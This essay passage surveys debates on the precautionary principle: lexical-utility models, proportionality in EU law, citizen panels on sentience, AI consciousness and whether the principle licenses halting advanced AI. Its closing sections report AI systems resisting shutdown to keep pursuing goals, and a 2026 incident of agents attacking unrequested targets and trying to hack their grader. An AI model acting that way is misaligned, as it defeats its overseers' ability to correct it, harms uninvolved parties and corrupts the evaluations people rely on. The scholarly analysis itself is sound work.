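A version of the principle that excluded every option with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe would exclude the fast phase-out for the same reason as the slow one. The fast phase-out would therefore fail Steel's consistency test, and the planner would have to look for another measure. The lexical rule instead compares the options with each other and selects the one with the lowest total chance of catastrophe. At least one option will meet this standard as long as the planner has a limited number of options and can compare their totals. She still has a reason to look for a better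 plan, such as closing coal plants first, but she can decide without finding one.

If no option could cause a catastrophe, as in the arsenic case, EU₁ is zero for all of them and only ordinary utility matters. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, point out that the model then gives the same answers as expected utility theory. They see it as a generalization of that theory, in which precaution follows from the usual rule of maximizing expected utility once some outcomes count as catastrophic. Boyer-Kassem had earlier asked Steel whether the precautionary principle extends risk aversion or is something else. In the lexical model it is something else, because the planner is distinctive in how she values outcomes.

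According to Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, Bartha and DesRoches identified a few problems in Steel's account and regretted that it wasn't quantitative. In the phase-out example, numbers let the planner compare two dangers that both meet the conditions of an if-then rule. Numbers also help when there are many small risks. For the 20 farm chemicals from the previous section, the lexical rule gives the same verdict on each chemical as on the whole set.

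But that verdict is to ban them all, unless giving them up would create a catastrophic risk of its own. Even the first chemical adds to the danger for pollinating insects, so no increase in harvests could justify it. Likewise, the government that let a dangerous industry expand in five stages would have to refuse the first stage. The model avoids contradiction by violating even the weak Archimedean condition. This position is considerably stricter than the one Stefánsson had earlier attributed to Steel's book, when he counted Steel among the defenders who accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

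Comparing totals also takes more knowledge than applying an if-then rule. Bartha and DesRoches reply that the probabilities need not be precise. In some of their examples, as Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne report, one need only know that the chance of an outcome isn't zero. If draining the reservoir completely would remove all danger of a collapse and create no other danger, the owners don't need to know how likely a collapse is. Ranges can also be enough. If the slow phase-out has a 5–9% chance of catastrophe and the fast one 2–4%, the fast one is better on every estimate.

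If the ranges overlap, however, the planner needs a further rule, because the meta-precautionary principle doesn't let her wait for better estimates.

### Which catastrophes count, and in what order

In its simplest form, the model gives every catastrophe the same value, −1. The famine in the planner's example would kill somewhat fewer people than the climate catastrophe, but the difference affects her choice only if her options have equal totals. Breaking ties by ordinary utility allows the model to rank the two gas tanks from the previous section correctly, but it still ranks a far deadlier catastrophe as better than a milder one that is slightly more likely.

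One way to avoid this is to add more levels. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne let people rank avoiding one kind of catastrophe above avoiding another, or put several kinds on the same level and trade them off. They focus mainly on precautions that wrong the people affected. For example, Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president, appealed to the precautionary principle in 2016 when he proposed detaining a few hundred people whom the intelligence services suspected of being dangerous.

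Under the model, someone who regards the detention of unconvicted suspects as the worst kind of catastrophe should reject the proposal, even if it would probably prevent a terrorist attack. If she puts terrorist attacks at the top instead, she should accept it for the smallest reduction in the chance of an attack. She has to weigh one against the other only if she puts both on the same level. The model takes this ranking as given, so Munthe's complaint that Steel needs an ethics of risk to choose a version of the principle applies here too, perhaps with more force, because the ranking settles the question almost by itself.

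The theorems in Steel and Bartha concern how to divide resources to maximize lexical utility when more than one catastrophe may happen, under various assumptions. As Stefánsson explains, if several equally bad catastrophes could happen together, their model minimizes the expected *number* of catastrophes. A catastrophe is "terminal" if nothing that happens after it makes any difference. Human extinction is probably the clearest example. For terminal catastrophes, the model minimizes the *probability* that one occurs.

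The two goals can lead to different budgets. In another invented example, two independent dangers each have a 20% chance of occurring, and there is enough money to remove 20 percentage points of risk in total.

| | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on one danger | 0.20 | 20% |
| Split the money equally | 0.20 | 19% |

If the catastrophes aren't terminal, the two budgets tie, and the planner chooses between them by ordinary utility. If they are terminal, the planner should split the money. Splitting leaves a 1% chance that both dangers would strike, and because extinction can happen only once, this overlap lowers the total chance of extinction.

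A planner who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophes can still divide the budget among several of them. In practice the division would probably depend more on how much risk each additional million removes than on which catastrophe is biggest. Suppose the first million spent on pandemics removes three points of risk and the second only one, while the first million spent on another danger removes two. A planner with two million should spend one million on each danger, which removes five points instead of four.

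Dividing money between preventing catastrophes and everything else is harder. Schools and parks seem to get nothing as long as another dollar could reduce the chance of catastrophe at all. Steel and Bartha nevertheless argue that their approach can recommend balancing disaster prevention with other concerns. This could happen in at least two ways. Further spending might stop reducing the risk, which would free the remaining money for other uses. Or neglecting other concerns might itself be dangerous, since a country with bad schools and a ruined economy will be worse at preventing later catastrophes. In either case, a planner can fund schools for the children's sake only when the options are equally good at preventing catastrophe.

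### The patient who makes it a catastrophe

Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh any chance of, for instance, a public health catastrophe. His main argument, however, is a trilemma about where catastrophe begins, which he illustrates with a government deciding whether to lock down the economy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. He uses letters instead of numbers, but suppose for concreteness that 10,000 patients needing intensive care within a given period would be a catastrophe.

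All the health experts agree that without a lockdown at most 9,999 extra patients will need intensive care. The government is about to decide that the economic gain from avoiding a lockdown outweighs this harm. Then the least trusted expert, who likes to be controversial, arrives late and predicts 10,000 patients, one more than the others' maximum. If the government gives his prediction a probability of one in a thousand, EU₁ without a lockdown falls from 0 to −0.001, and no economic gain can now justify staying open.

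A defender could say that the 10,000th patient is that important. Perhaps the country has only 9,999 intensive-care beds, so doctors would have to refuse one of 10,000 patients. Stefánsson replies that this still means only one person goes without a bed, and each patient faces on average a one-in-10,000 chance of being that person. That is tragic, but it can't explain why a large enough economic gain justifies risking 9,999 patients while no gain, however large, justifies risking 10,000.

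Counting every single death as a catastrophe doesn't seem to help either. Steel and Bartha suggest this might make sense in a Covid-19 triage case, and the staff of a small intensive care unit may well see it that way. But as Stefánsson points out, the lockdown is a policy for a whole society. A government that counted every death as a catastrophe would also have to ban nearly all driving if that saved one life, however inconvenient the ban was.

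The defender might instead make the threshold vague, as the threshold for baldness is. One more patient then never turns something that is clearly not a catastrophe into one. Stefánsson shows how this can lead to a circle:

1. Policy 0 leads to 9,000 patients, which is clearly not a catastrophe.
2. Policy 1 leads to one more patient and a large enough economic gain to make up for that patient, so the government should prefer it to policy 0. Policy 2 adds another patient and another gain, and so on.
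3. Policy 2,000 leads to 11,000 patients, which clearly is a catastrophe. No economic gain can make up for that, so the government should prefer policy 0 to policy 2,000.

Each policy is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last. To avoid this, the defender could say that somewhere in the middle there is no fact about which of two neighboring policies the government should choose. If the government may then choose either, the rule still permits it to move from each policy to the next and then back to the first. If it may choose neither, and those are its only options, the rule permits nothing, which is the paralysis the model was supposed to prevent.

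The jump at 10,000 patients looks less dramatic with realistic forecasts, which never completely rule out reaching that number. Suppose the chance of reaching 10,000 patients is 3% without a lockdown and 1% with one, and the late-arriving expert raises the first figure to 3.1%. His opinion makes no difference, but only because the rule already required a lockdown, however much it harmed the economy. Two realistic forecasts almost never give exactly the same chance of catastrophe, so the planner would almost never use ordinary utility. She could treat chances within a percentage point of each other as equal, but then small increases could add up, and the five-stage argument against rules that ignore small differences would apply again.

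### Risks too small to count

Stefánsson grants that human extinction, the collapse of an ecosystem or a climatic tipping point may differ in kind from a near miss. He grants this only for the sake of argument, because one could say that extinction is just the lowest point on a scale of how many people will ever live. If they do differ in kind, a planner can count extinction as a catastrophe without drawing an arbitrary line between numbers of victims.

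She may still have to draw an arbitrary line between probabilities. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, tested its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some critics, including the German biochemistry professor Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed lawsuits over the collider, and CERN's safety review found no reason for concern because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson agrees with the courts but doubts that anyone was entitled to be 100% certain that the collider was safe. If Rössler's arguments deserved any credence at all, the lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon the collider, whatever physicists might have learned from it.

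The rule might not require abandoning the collider, because doing so could also conceivably lead to extinction. But the planner would then have to choose whichever option had the lower chance of extinction, even if the difference were only one in a trillion.

An obvious amendment is to ignore risks below some limit. Suppose the limit is one in a billion and Rössler's arguments bring the risk to 0.9 in a billion, so CERN may proceed. If a second dissenting professor then raises the risk to 1.1 in a billion, CERN must stop. If the limit is vague, the planner's preferences become circular again. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government more and more economic growth in exchange for a growing risk of extinction. Each offer seems slightly better than the last, but eventually the risk is clearly too large to ignore, and the government prefers the first offer to the latest one. A limit can also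 make the planner indifferent between two options that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of extinction, so the rule needs an exception for such cases.

He admits that the argument about probabilities is less troubling than the one about patients, because anyone attracted to lexical utilities should have expected it. Many people who give absolute priority to preventing extinction will probably also accept the consequences for the collider.

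Bartha, DesRoches and Steel do not appear to have published a reply to the trilemma. Smith offers the most relevant later proposal, although he aims to show how decision theory can represent lexical priorities, not to defend them. He combines several utilities with a limit below which risks don't count, but he defines the limit by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable. A particular ticket is very unlikely to win a large lottery, for example, but its winning would need no special explanation. A black hole at CERN would need one, and a second professor's worry might raise its probability without making it any less abnormal.

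This proposal could stop a series of dissenting professors from pushing a far-fetched risk over the threshold. But Stefánsson had already argued against a 2022 version of it, on the grounds that Smith's measure of abnormality is precise enough to create the same kind of jump, since of two outcomes just on either side of the threshold, one counts for everything and the other for nothing. The proposal also doesn't help with the intensive-care example, where the problem is how many patients it takes to make a catastrophe.

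### A useful approximation

Bartha and DesRoches also offer a defense that doesn't depend on believing in absolute priority. Stefánsson quotes them as describing two situations in which a planner could use lexical utilities for practical reasons. In one, the stakes are high, but the utilities and probabilities are too indeterminate for standard decision theory to give an answer. In the other, her preferences are discontinuous only "given the realistic range of utilities and probabilities". Steel and Bartha similarly argue that the model may be a good enough approximation, and may work better in practice than one that requires precise probabilities.

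The dam example shows when this would be true. Suppose a collapse would be 10 million points bad, and the other effects of any decision about the water level could gain or lose at most 500 points on the same scale. Then the lexical rule and the ordinary calculation agree whenever the options differ in risk by more than 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Lowering the water reduced the risk by 20 times that much, so the owners can skip the calculation. If lowering it had reduced the risk only from 1% to 0.999%, the lexical rule would give the wrong answer.

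A planner therefore needs to know roughly how bad the catastrophe would be and whether her options differ meaningfully in risk, but she doesn't need exact figures. This seems feasible for a dam or a pandemic, but much less so for the collider, where the risk was far too small for anyone to estimate.

Stefánsson largely accepts the practical case for the model. He concedes that his own examples rely on unrealistically exact predictions, and that the model may often do better than cost-benefit analysis when a catastrophe is possible and the probabilities are poorly known. He recommends using it cautiously near the thresholds.

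The practical defense makes it hard to treat the precautionary principle as a rival to cost-benefit analysis. If the lexical rule is justified because it approximates what a well-informed calculation would recommend, then the calculation is the standard, and the planner should abandon the rule whenever she has good evidence that the two disagree.

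## What makes a precaution proportionate, and who decides

Steel wants precautions to be proportionate, and so do most of the officials, judges and philosophers who use the principle. The word suggests comparing what a measure costs with what it prevents. Cost-benefit analysts already do that, so a skeptic may wonder what the precautionary principle adds. If proportionality means something else, someone still has to decide how much precaution is enough.

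### Cost-benefit analysis under another name?

Turner and Hartzell complained in 2004 that the Wingspread statement doesn't specify how much precaution is too much, or who must pay for it. Steel's proportionality requirement seems to answer the first question, but Derek Turner objected in 2013 that Steel could not weigh a measure against a threat without bringing back cost-benefit analysis.

According to Munthe, Steel thinks his approach improves on such analysis because it has room for a wider range of values and can handle ignorance that numerical models either leave out or deal with by ad hoc assumptions. Munthe finds this convincing, but it doesn't yet follow that the two methods would lead to different decisions.

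An invented case shows where they differ. A factory uses a solvent that may be seeping into a city's groundwater. If it is, 5,000 people will become seriously ill, and an analyst values the damage at €1,000 million. The city uses the following version of the precautionary principle:

> If a plausible mechanism links an action to serious illness in 1,000 people or more, the city must prevent that action or greatly reduce the danger.

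The city has three possible precautions. Closing the factory would cost €15 million, but 2,000 patients would become seriously ill without a medicine that only this factory makes. A filter would cost €20 million and remove 90% of the danger. A safer solvent would cost €60 million and remove all of it.

On Steel's account, closure fails the consistency test because it would make 2,000 patients seriously ill. The filter and the safer solvent both pass, and the filter is the more efficient choice because it is cheaper. The city needs to know what each measure costs and whether the mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't need a probability.

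An analyst would instead add up the expected costs. She would value the patients' illness at the same rate as everyone else's, which brings the total cost of closure to €415 million.

| | If the chance of seepage is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Install the filter | 21 | 30 | 70 |
| Use the safer solvent | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Close the factory | 415 | 415 | 415 |

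The two methods agree if the chance is 10%. If it is 1%, the analyst would do nothing, while Steel would still have the city install the filter. One would expect this disagreement, and Stefánsson counts Steel among the philosophers whose principle can conflict with standard cost-benefit analysis. If the chance is 50%, the analyst would pay for the safer solvent, but the filter is still the efficient choice, so the precautionary method gives people less protection. Steel could avoid this with a version that requires the city to remove the danger completely, but he would need a reason to choose that version.

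The methods differ, but an analyst can still put an implied price on Steel's choice. If the chance is 1%, the filter removes 0.9 percentage points of risk for €20 million. By her standards, that is worth it only if the damage would be at least €2,200 million, more than twice her estimate. The city may have good reasons for paying so much, such as a duty not to expose people to dangers they never agreed to, but those reasons don't come from consistency or efficiency.

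Munthe's ethics of risk would allow quite a high "price of precaution" in some circumstances and only a low one in others, depending on how well one can justify the harm and knowledge conditions. This doesn't give the city a figure, but it does require the city to defend the €20 million openly. Under Steel's procedure, by contrast, the choice of which version of the principle to apply could settle the matter before anyone had discussed it.

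Steel's complaint that uncertainty paralyzes cost-benefit analysis is also only partly right. The analyst can calculate that the filter is the best choice whenever the chance of seepage is between about 2.2% and 40%. If toxicologists think the chance is between 5% and 30%, she can recommend the filter without a more precise estimate. She is stuck only if their range crosses either of those thresholds or if they can't give a range.

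In *Precaution and proportionality in the management of global environmental change*, Iverson and Perrings consider proportionality unresolved when early evidence is too limited to assign probabilities. They see disagreement about how to keep costs in proportion to protection as a major obstacle to applying the principle internationally. Steel's procedure has the advantage of yielding a recommendation even without probabilities, but whether that recommendation is worth its cost remains open.

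### The European legal test

Officials in the European Union have their own definition of proportionality. The EU's treaty has named the precautionary principle as a basis of environmental policy since 1992 but doesn't define it. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained in its *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* how it intended to apply the principle. Officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If this gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the risk uncertain, they may act, subject to several requirements:

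- *Proportionality*: the measure must fit the chosen level of protection. A total ban may be excessive, although sometimes nothing else will work.
- *Non-discrimination*: officials must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise.
- *Comparability*, which the Commission calls "consistency": the measure should resemble those already taken in similar areas where the scientific data are available.
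- *Examination of benefits and costs*: officials must compare action with inaction, in the short and the long term. They should include an economic analysis where this is appropriate and feasible, but they should also consider matters such as public acceptance.
- *Review*: officials must reconsider the measure as new scientific data appear.

Officials should also be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

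The proportionality requirement differs from Steel's in that officials compare the measure with a chosen level of protection. Suppose the city has decided that its water may carry at most a 0.5% chance of causing mass illness. If the chance of seepage is 1%, the filter is enough, because it reduces the chance to 0.1%. If the chance is 10%, the filter reduces it only to 1%, so the city needs the safer solvent. A city with a 2% limit could use the filter in both cases, or do nothing in the first. The requirement doesn't help anyone choose between these limits. The Commission describes judging what level of risk is acceptable as an "eminently political responsibility".

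Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, think initiatives like the Communication have barely made the principle less ambiguous. That seems a little harsh, since a company can at least use the requirements to challenge a measure in court, as several pesticide makers did.

In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the risk to bees. Two manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued, arguing among other things that the restrictions were disproportionate. Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it is suited to its aim, no less burdensome measure would achieve that aim equally well, and its disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim. But when officials have to make complex scientific and political assessments, judges overturn a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

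The EU's General Court upheld the restrictions in May 2018. The judges wrote that the precautionary principle requires authorities to prevent potential risks to health, safety and the environment "by giving precedence" to those interests over economic ones. This can't mean that any gain in safety outweighs any cost (a form of lexical priority), because officials would then have no reason to examine the costs.

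On the same day, the court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, because the Commission had not assessed their effects beforehand. The judges did not conclude that fipronil was safe or that restricting it cost too much. A court that gives officials this much discretion can make them examine the costs, but it will rarely overturn how they weigh those costs against the benefits. If the city had assessed the effects of its order beforehand, the factory's owners would probably lose their case whether it had ordered the filter or the safer solvent.

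Defenders of the official definitions argue that critics of the principle often attack demands the European texts don't make, such as proof of absolute safety or a ban whenever someone imagines a danger. The texts mainly concern evidence. Scientists have good reason to wait for strong evidence before they accept a claim, because later research will build on it, but a regulator can have good reason to act sooner. She should assess the strength of the same evidence in the same way, but she may act on less of it. This also avoids the double counting that worried Manson, because her caution affects her decision but not her reading of the science.

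On this view, there must also be evidence for the particular danger. For example, the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella contributes to autism came from a fraudulent paper, and good studies have found no connection. Nobody can prove with certainty that the vaccine never contributes to autism, but the idea that it protects against autism is no less plausible, so the principle gives parents no reason to refuse the vaccine.

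This defense works well against the charge that the principle is unscientific, but less well against Sunstein's objection. Restricting an insecticide may save bees or farm workers but also allow malaria to spread, and there may be respectable evidence for both effects. Defenders grant that the official principle can't be used to choose between two dangers of equal priority without other rules. Putting health before economic interests doesn't settle the choice either, since both dangers concern health or the environment.

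The review requirement may be harder to meet than it looks, and a precaution that was proportionate at first can become excessive if nobody revises it. In 1974, 11 researchers called on their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists used the pause to study the dangers, and in 1975 they agreed to resume work with safeguards. Twenty years later Paul Berg, who had helped start the pause, and Maxine Singer wrote that researchers had since done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Legislators in Europe nevertheless kept rules on genetic modification that reflected the uncertainties of the 1970s.

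### Asking the public

If the acceptable level of risk is a political matter, one might let members of the public choose it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) develops a procedure for this in cases involving beings that may be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. These include octopuses, insects, some patients with brain injuries and possibly AI systems.

Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design and assess precautions. In his view, people whose decisions could cause a candidate to suffer are reckless or negligent if they don't consider which precautions would be proportionate. The critical review *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that he needs this principle because the duty to avoid causing gratuitous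 suffering, which he treats as more basic, gives no guidance when nobody knows what can suffer.

Experts decide whether something is a sentience candidate, and a panel of ordinary citizens decides what to do about it. Birch wants to avoid a "tyranny of expert values", in which scientific advisers settle moral questions without anyone examining their values. The panel puts each proposal through four tests. Take the common practice of boiling crabs alive:

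1. *Permissibility in principle*. Could the measure be acceptable in the right circumstances? It must not violate absolute human rights, such as freedom from torture, or depart too far from shared values. Requiring cooks to stun crabs first easily passes.
2. *Adequacy*. Does the measure reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible measure would? A leaflet that most cooks ignore would fail.
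3. *Reasonable necessity*. Does the measure avoid costs and harms beyond those reasonably necessary for adequacy? If stunning is adequate, a ban on selling crab goes too far.
4. *Consistency*. Does the measure fit with how people treat other risks, including any that the measure itself creates? Here the panel might ask whether stunning is dangerous for kitchen staff.

Birch himself considers it proportionate to ban boiling animals alive without stunning them, but he offers this as a proposal for panels to discuss.

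The adequacy test corrects the weakness in Steel's efficiency requirement that the factory case exposed. If the chance of seepage is 50%, the filter leaves a 5% chance of mass illness. A panel would probably find that unacceptable and ask for the safer solvent, even though the filter is cheaper.

But satisfying the second half of the adequacy test could be very expensive. Suppose the panel accepts no risk, no safer solvent exists, and closing the factory isn't an option. The filter removes 90% of the risk for €20 million, and a better one removes 91% for €500 million. Neither reduces the risk to an acceptable level, so the test requires the better filter. Reasonable necessity doesn't obviously prevent this, because the extra €480 million is necessary for adequacy as Birch defines it. The panel could ask whether it can justify the expense to those who must pay, or it could decide to tolerate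 some risk after all, but either way it would be weighing costs against benefits.

Birch accepts that panels may use cost-benefit analysis. Experts can present the results when the panel discusses adequacy and reasonable necessity, but its valuations must not settle the decision without scrutiny. In the factory case, the panel would see the table and could dispute whether €1,000 million is a sensible value for 5,000 illnesses.

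### Four kinds of consistency

Birch agrees with Steel's emphasis on consistency but uses the word more broadly, to include requirements specific to a field. In animal welfare, for instance, any difference between the protection of vertebrates and invertebrates should be based on evidence, not prejudice.

He also wants panels to consider past decisions, but he disagrees with the Commission that new measures should be comparable to old ones, because this gives decisions a conservative bias when the evidence changes quickly. He would let a panel break with precedent if it does so knowingly and for good reasons. This is sensible, especially for animals that earlier lawmakers ignored.

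Measures taken at the same time should not work against each other. In the summer of 2020, the British government subsidized restaurant meals to encourage people to eat out while preparing for a second wave of Covid-19. Each policy may have had merit, but their goals conflicted.

The remaining kind, which is close to Steel's own, requires that a precaution not create a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it. Birch's example is closing schools during the pandemic. Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that closures put children at risk of lost learning, isolation, abuse and shorter lives, and that the precautionary principle therefore favored keeping schools open. A panel might find closures adequate and reasonably necessary against the virus, then find the same of keeping schools open to protect children from the harms of closure.

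Birch would first look for a measure that is proportionate to both risks. If there isn't one, the panel has to judge which risk is more serious. The British government kept schools open during the November 2020 lockdown but closed them in January 2021, when a new variant was spreading. The government could conclude from Steel's test only that the version of the principle it was using could not justify the closures. Birch's procedure leads to a decision, but only because the panel can make a value judgment when the rule doesn't settle the question.

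### How far to trust a panel

Birch's panels would have about 150 members, randomly selected to reflect the population. They would meet for around six days and deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. They could add members from groups that a decision would especially affect, including people who speak for those who can't take part, such as the relatives of unconscious patients.

Experts would have to express their uncertainty in standard terms. On the British government's scale, an outcome counts as a "realistic possibility" only if its probability is at least 40%. Birch considers that threshold much too high. A choice of words like this could make the knowledge condition stricter without the panel noticing.

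Whoever draws up the options also has a lot of influence. Experts chose the shortlists for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and Birch found no sign that members ever considered the Green Party's more radical plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 a ton by 2030. Support for a vague option also doesn't show which specific policy people prefer. Almost everyone in the assembly supported more forests and better forest management, but so did all the political parties, whose 2019 promises ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Birch would publish specific proposals in advance and let interested groups add other feasible ones.

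The philosopher Cristina Lafont's more basic objection is that people outside the panel would have to obey a decision without understanding the reasons for it, because they haven't heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion. She gives the example of a panel that becomes convinced veganism should be compulsory. Imposing the law would hardly be democratic, but if the government holds a referendum, voters will follow their own opinions.

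Birch replies that this example is too radical. His panels start from wide agreement that people should take proportionate steps against the risk of suffering, and they decide only what those steps are. He makes an exception when a recommendation contradicts a government's core policies. For instance, if a panel called for a moratorium on AI but the government had won an election on a promise to invest in it, he would support a referendum as a last resort.

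This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what panels can do. They can decide whether cooks should stun crabs, but voters decide on the most expensive precautions. Someone therefore has to estimate how much a precaution will cost before the panel can know whether its decision will stand.

Consent offers another way to decide who should have a say. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar argue that the precautionary principle is a political principle, not a moral one. They say modern societies want to pursue many goals while avoiding morally unacceptable risks, meaning risks imposed on people who haven't consented. In an example they borrow from Petrenko and McArthur, a person may choose to play Russian roulette with his own life but must not play it with someone else's, even if the chance of death is one in many millions.

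Taken literally, this would rule out far too much, since every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. A panel could provide a rough substitute for consent when its members resemble the people at risk, as they would in the factory case. Crabs are a harder case because a majority of humans might accept almost any amount of suffering in animals that can't vote. Birch acknowledges that a panel may decline to add anyone to speak for animals. He thinks humans have to choose for themselves to take other beings' interests into account. That is probably true politically, but it doesn't make the result proportionate.

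### Fine judgments and coarse laws

Even if a panel reaches a finely balanced judgment, lawmakers may not be able to write it into law, so Klein expects laws based on the precautionary principle to be coarse. He raised this problem in response to Birch's earlier work on animals, although he finds it plausible to extend the principle to animal sentience.

Birch divides decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and prawns, into two groups. He counts adults of the group that includes crabs and lobsters as sentience candidates, but treats the other group, which includes many farmed prawns, only as a priority for further research. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all decapods. A law that followed the evidence more closely would be harder to understand and enforce, and Parliament would have to amend it as new studies appeared.

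Klein suggests filling the gap with a comparison to the ethics of studying looted artifacts. The comparison might help. An archaeologist may refuse to study an antiquity of doubtful origin even when no law forbids it, because her work could raise its value and encourage more looting. She can consider details that a statute would have to leave out, such as how strong the suspicion is.

Birch's proposals partly meet the objection. He would require companies that want to farm insects, or other animals that lack welfare rules, to obtain a license and sign up to a code of good practice. The law could then stay simple while the code contained the details. He also thinks laboratories, companies and individual chefs could apply the four tests to their own decisions. But they would then be judging their own precautions, and a chef who likes fresh crab may not be impartial about how much stunning is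 reasonably necessary.

### Precautions for AI that might be conscious

Birch's procedure depends on experts being able to identify sentience candidates. McClelland argues in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (August 2026) that this won't work for AI. Ignoring the welfare of sentient machines may cause suffering on an industrial scale, while protecting machines that feel nothing wastes resources that could have helped people or animals. The precautionary approach is to take measures that require fairly few resources once the probability of sentience passes some threshold.

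Suppose precautions apply once the chance that an AI system is conscious reaches 5%, and experts' estimates for one system range from 0.1% to 30%. Nobody can then tell whether the precautions apply to it. McClelland doubts that further research will narrow the range, because theories of consciousness differ on what to look for and on whether a computer could be conscious.

Others have proposed not building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, which would avoid the need to estimate probabilities. McClelland replies that people also disagree about which systems these are. Some people confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, while others don't.

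He suggests asking about valence, the quality that makes an experience good or bad for whoever has it. Sharks can't distinguish colors, so we can conclude, without knowing whether they are conscious, that they don't experience color. Similarly, if an AI has no states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious.

This helps the precautionary principle only by identifying some systems that need no protection. A system that probably has such states might still be unconscious. Developers who protect every such system may spend a great deal on machines that feel nothing, but if they first estimate the probability of consciousness, they face the original problem again. McClelland therefore concludes that this revision is not really an improvement, and he would rather avoid building AI with such states.

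His objection is strongest against a fixed probability threshold. Under Steel's meta-precautionary principle, developers would have to use a different rule. Birch avoids a numerical threshold and insists that people reach a decision instead of leaving the matter open indefinitely. A panel could, for example, require a precaution that imposes little burden whenever a credible theory of consciousness implies that a system may be sentient. This rule might protect many machines unnecessarily, but it would be workable. Birch also supports more burdensome precautions, such as a ban on octopus farming.

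Avoiding AI with valenced states also requires someone to decide which systems have them. McClelland admits that this line is uncertain but expects ordinary research to make it clearer. Researchers have found what they call "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, and models sometimes leave certain kinds of conversation when given the option. But a model may have learned such behavior from human writing, or may be playing a role. Developers who wanted to follow his advice today would have to rely on this ambiguous evidence.

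They would also have to know what they were giving up. McClelland grants that if advanced AI turned out to require valenced states, avoiding those states would mean losing the benefits of advanced AI. He leaves it to critics to show that it does require them. Whether the precaution is proportionate could depend almost entirely on this requirement, and placing the burden of proof on critics doesn't settle how large a loss would be worth accepting.

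## Would the principle license a halt to advanced AI development?

A halt is a stop to some or all development of the most capable AI systems, whether by one company, by agreement among states or by law. Most people who call for one are worried about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. Some are almost certain it would be fatal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites a recent book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban for that reason.

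A precautionary argument for a halt needs much less certainty. It needs a version of the principle whose harm and knowledge conditions the threat meets, and the halt has to pass Steel's consistency test under that same version. The following one is modeled on the version he applies to climate change:

> If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end people's control over their own future, people must stop or significantly restrict it.

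### Does the threat qualify?

Human extinction would satisfy any harm condition, so the dispute is about evidence. The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the evidence is already good enough to oblige states to regulate AI under international law. They say the precautionary principle's spread from environmental treaties into public health and product safety makes it a general principle of international law. They take their standard of evidence from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In 2011 its seabed chamber held that states must take precautions even where the science is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They think the warnings of many leading AI researchers meet this standard. They also appeal to the human right to life, partly because human rights courts could hear a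 case about AI.

The legal part of this argument is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues themselves mention a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 knew of no authoritative ruling recognizing the principle as part of general international law. They also mention a scholar who thinks the principle still applies only to the environment. But the standard of evidence is useful whether or not it binds states.

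Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but that figure seems to come from a different survey. The version above also requires a mechanism, and a survey only shows what researchers believe. The mechanism they describe has two parts. People cannot specify everything they want, so a system may pursue its goal in ways they never intended. A capable enough system may also resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal if it is off.

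The critics they quote assume a much stricter standard. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while "there is no consensus that we face existential risks", and that regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precautionary policies create unnecessary barriers because of exaggerated fears. Waiting for a consensus may mean waiting until someone has built the dangerous system. Steel's meta-precautionary principle rules out such a standard, because unsettled science could delay action indefinitely.

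Even if we accept the low standard, a more serious objection concerns the individual steps of the mechanism. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the Noahpinion blog, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up progress in AI capabilities or whether it would create severe risks. It still recommends some preparatory action.

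Evidence from 2026 supports some of the steps. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

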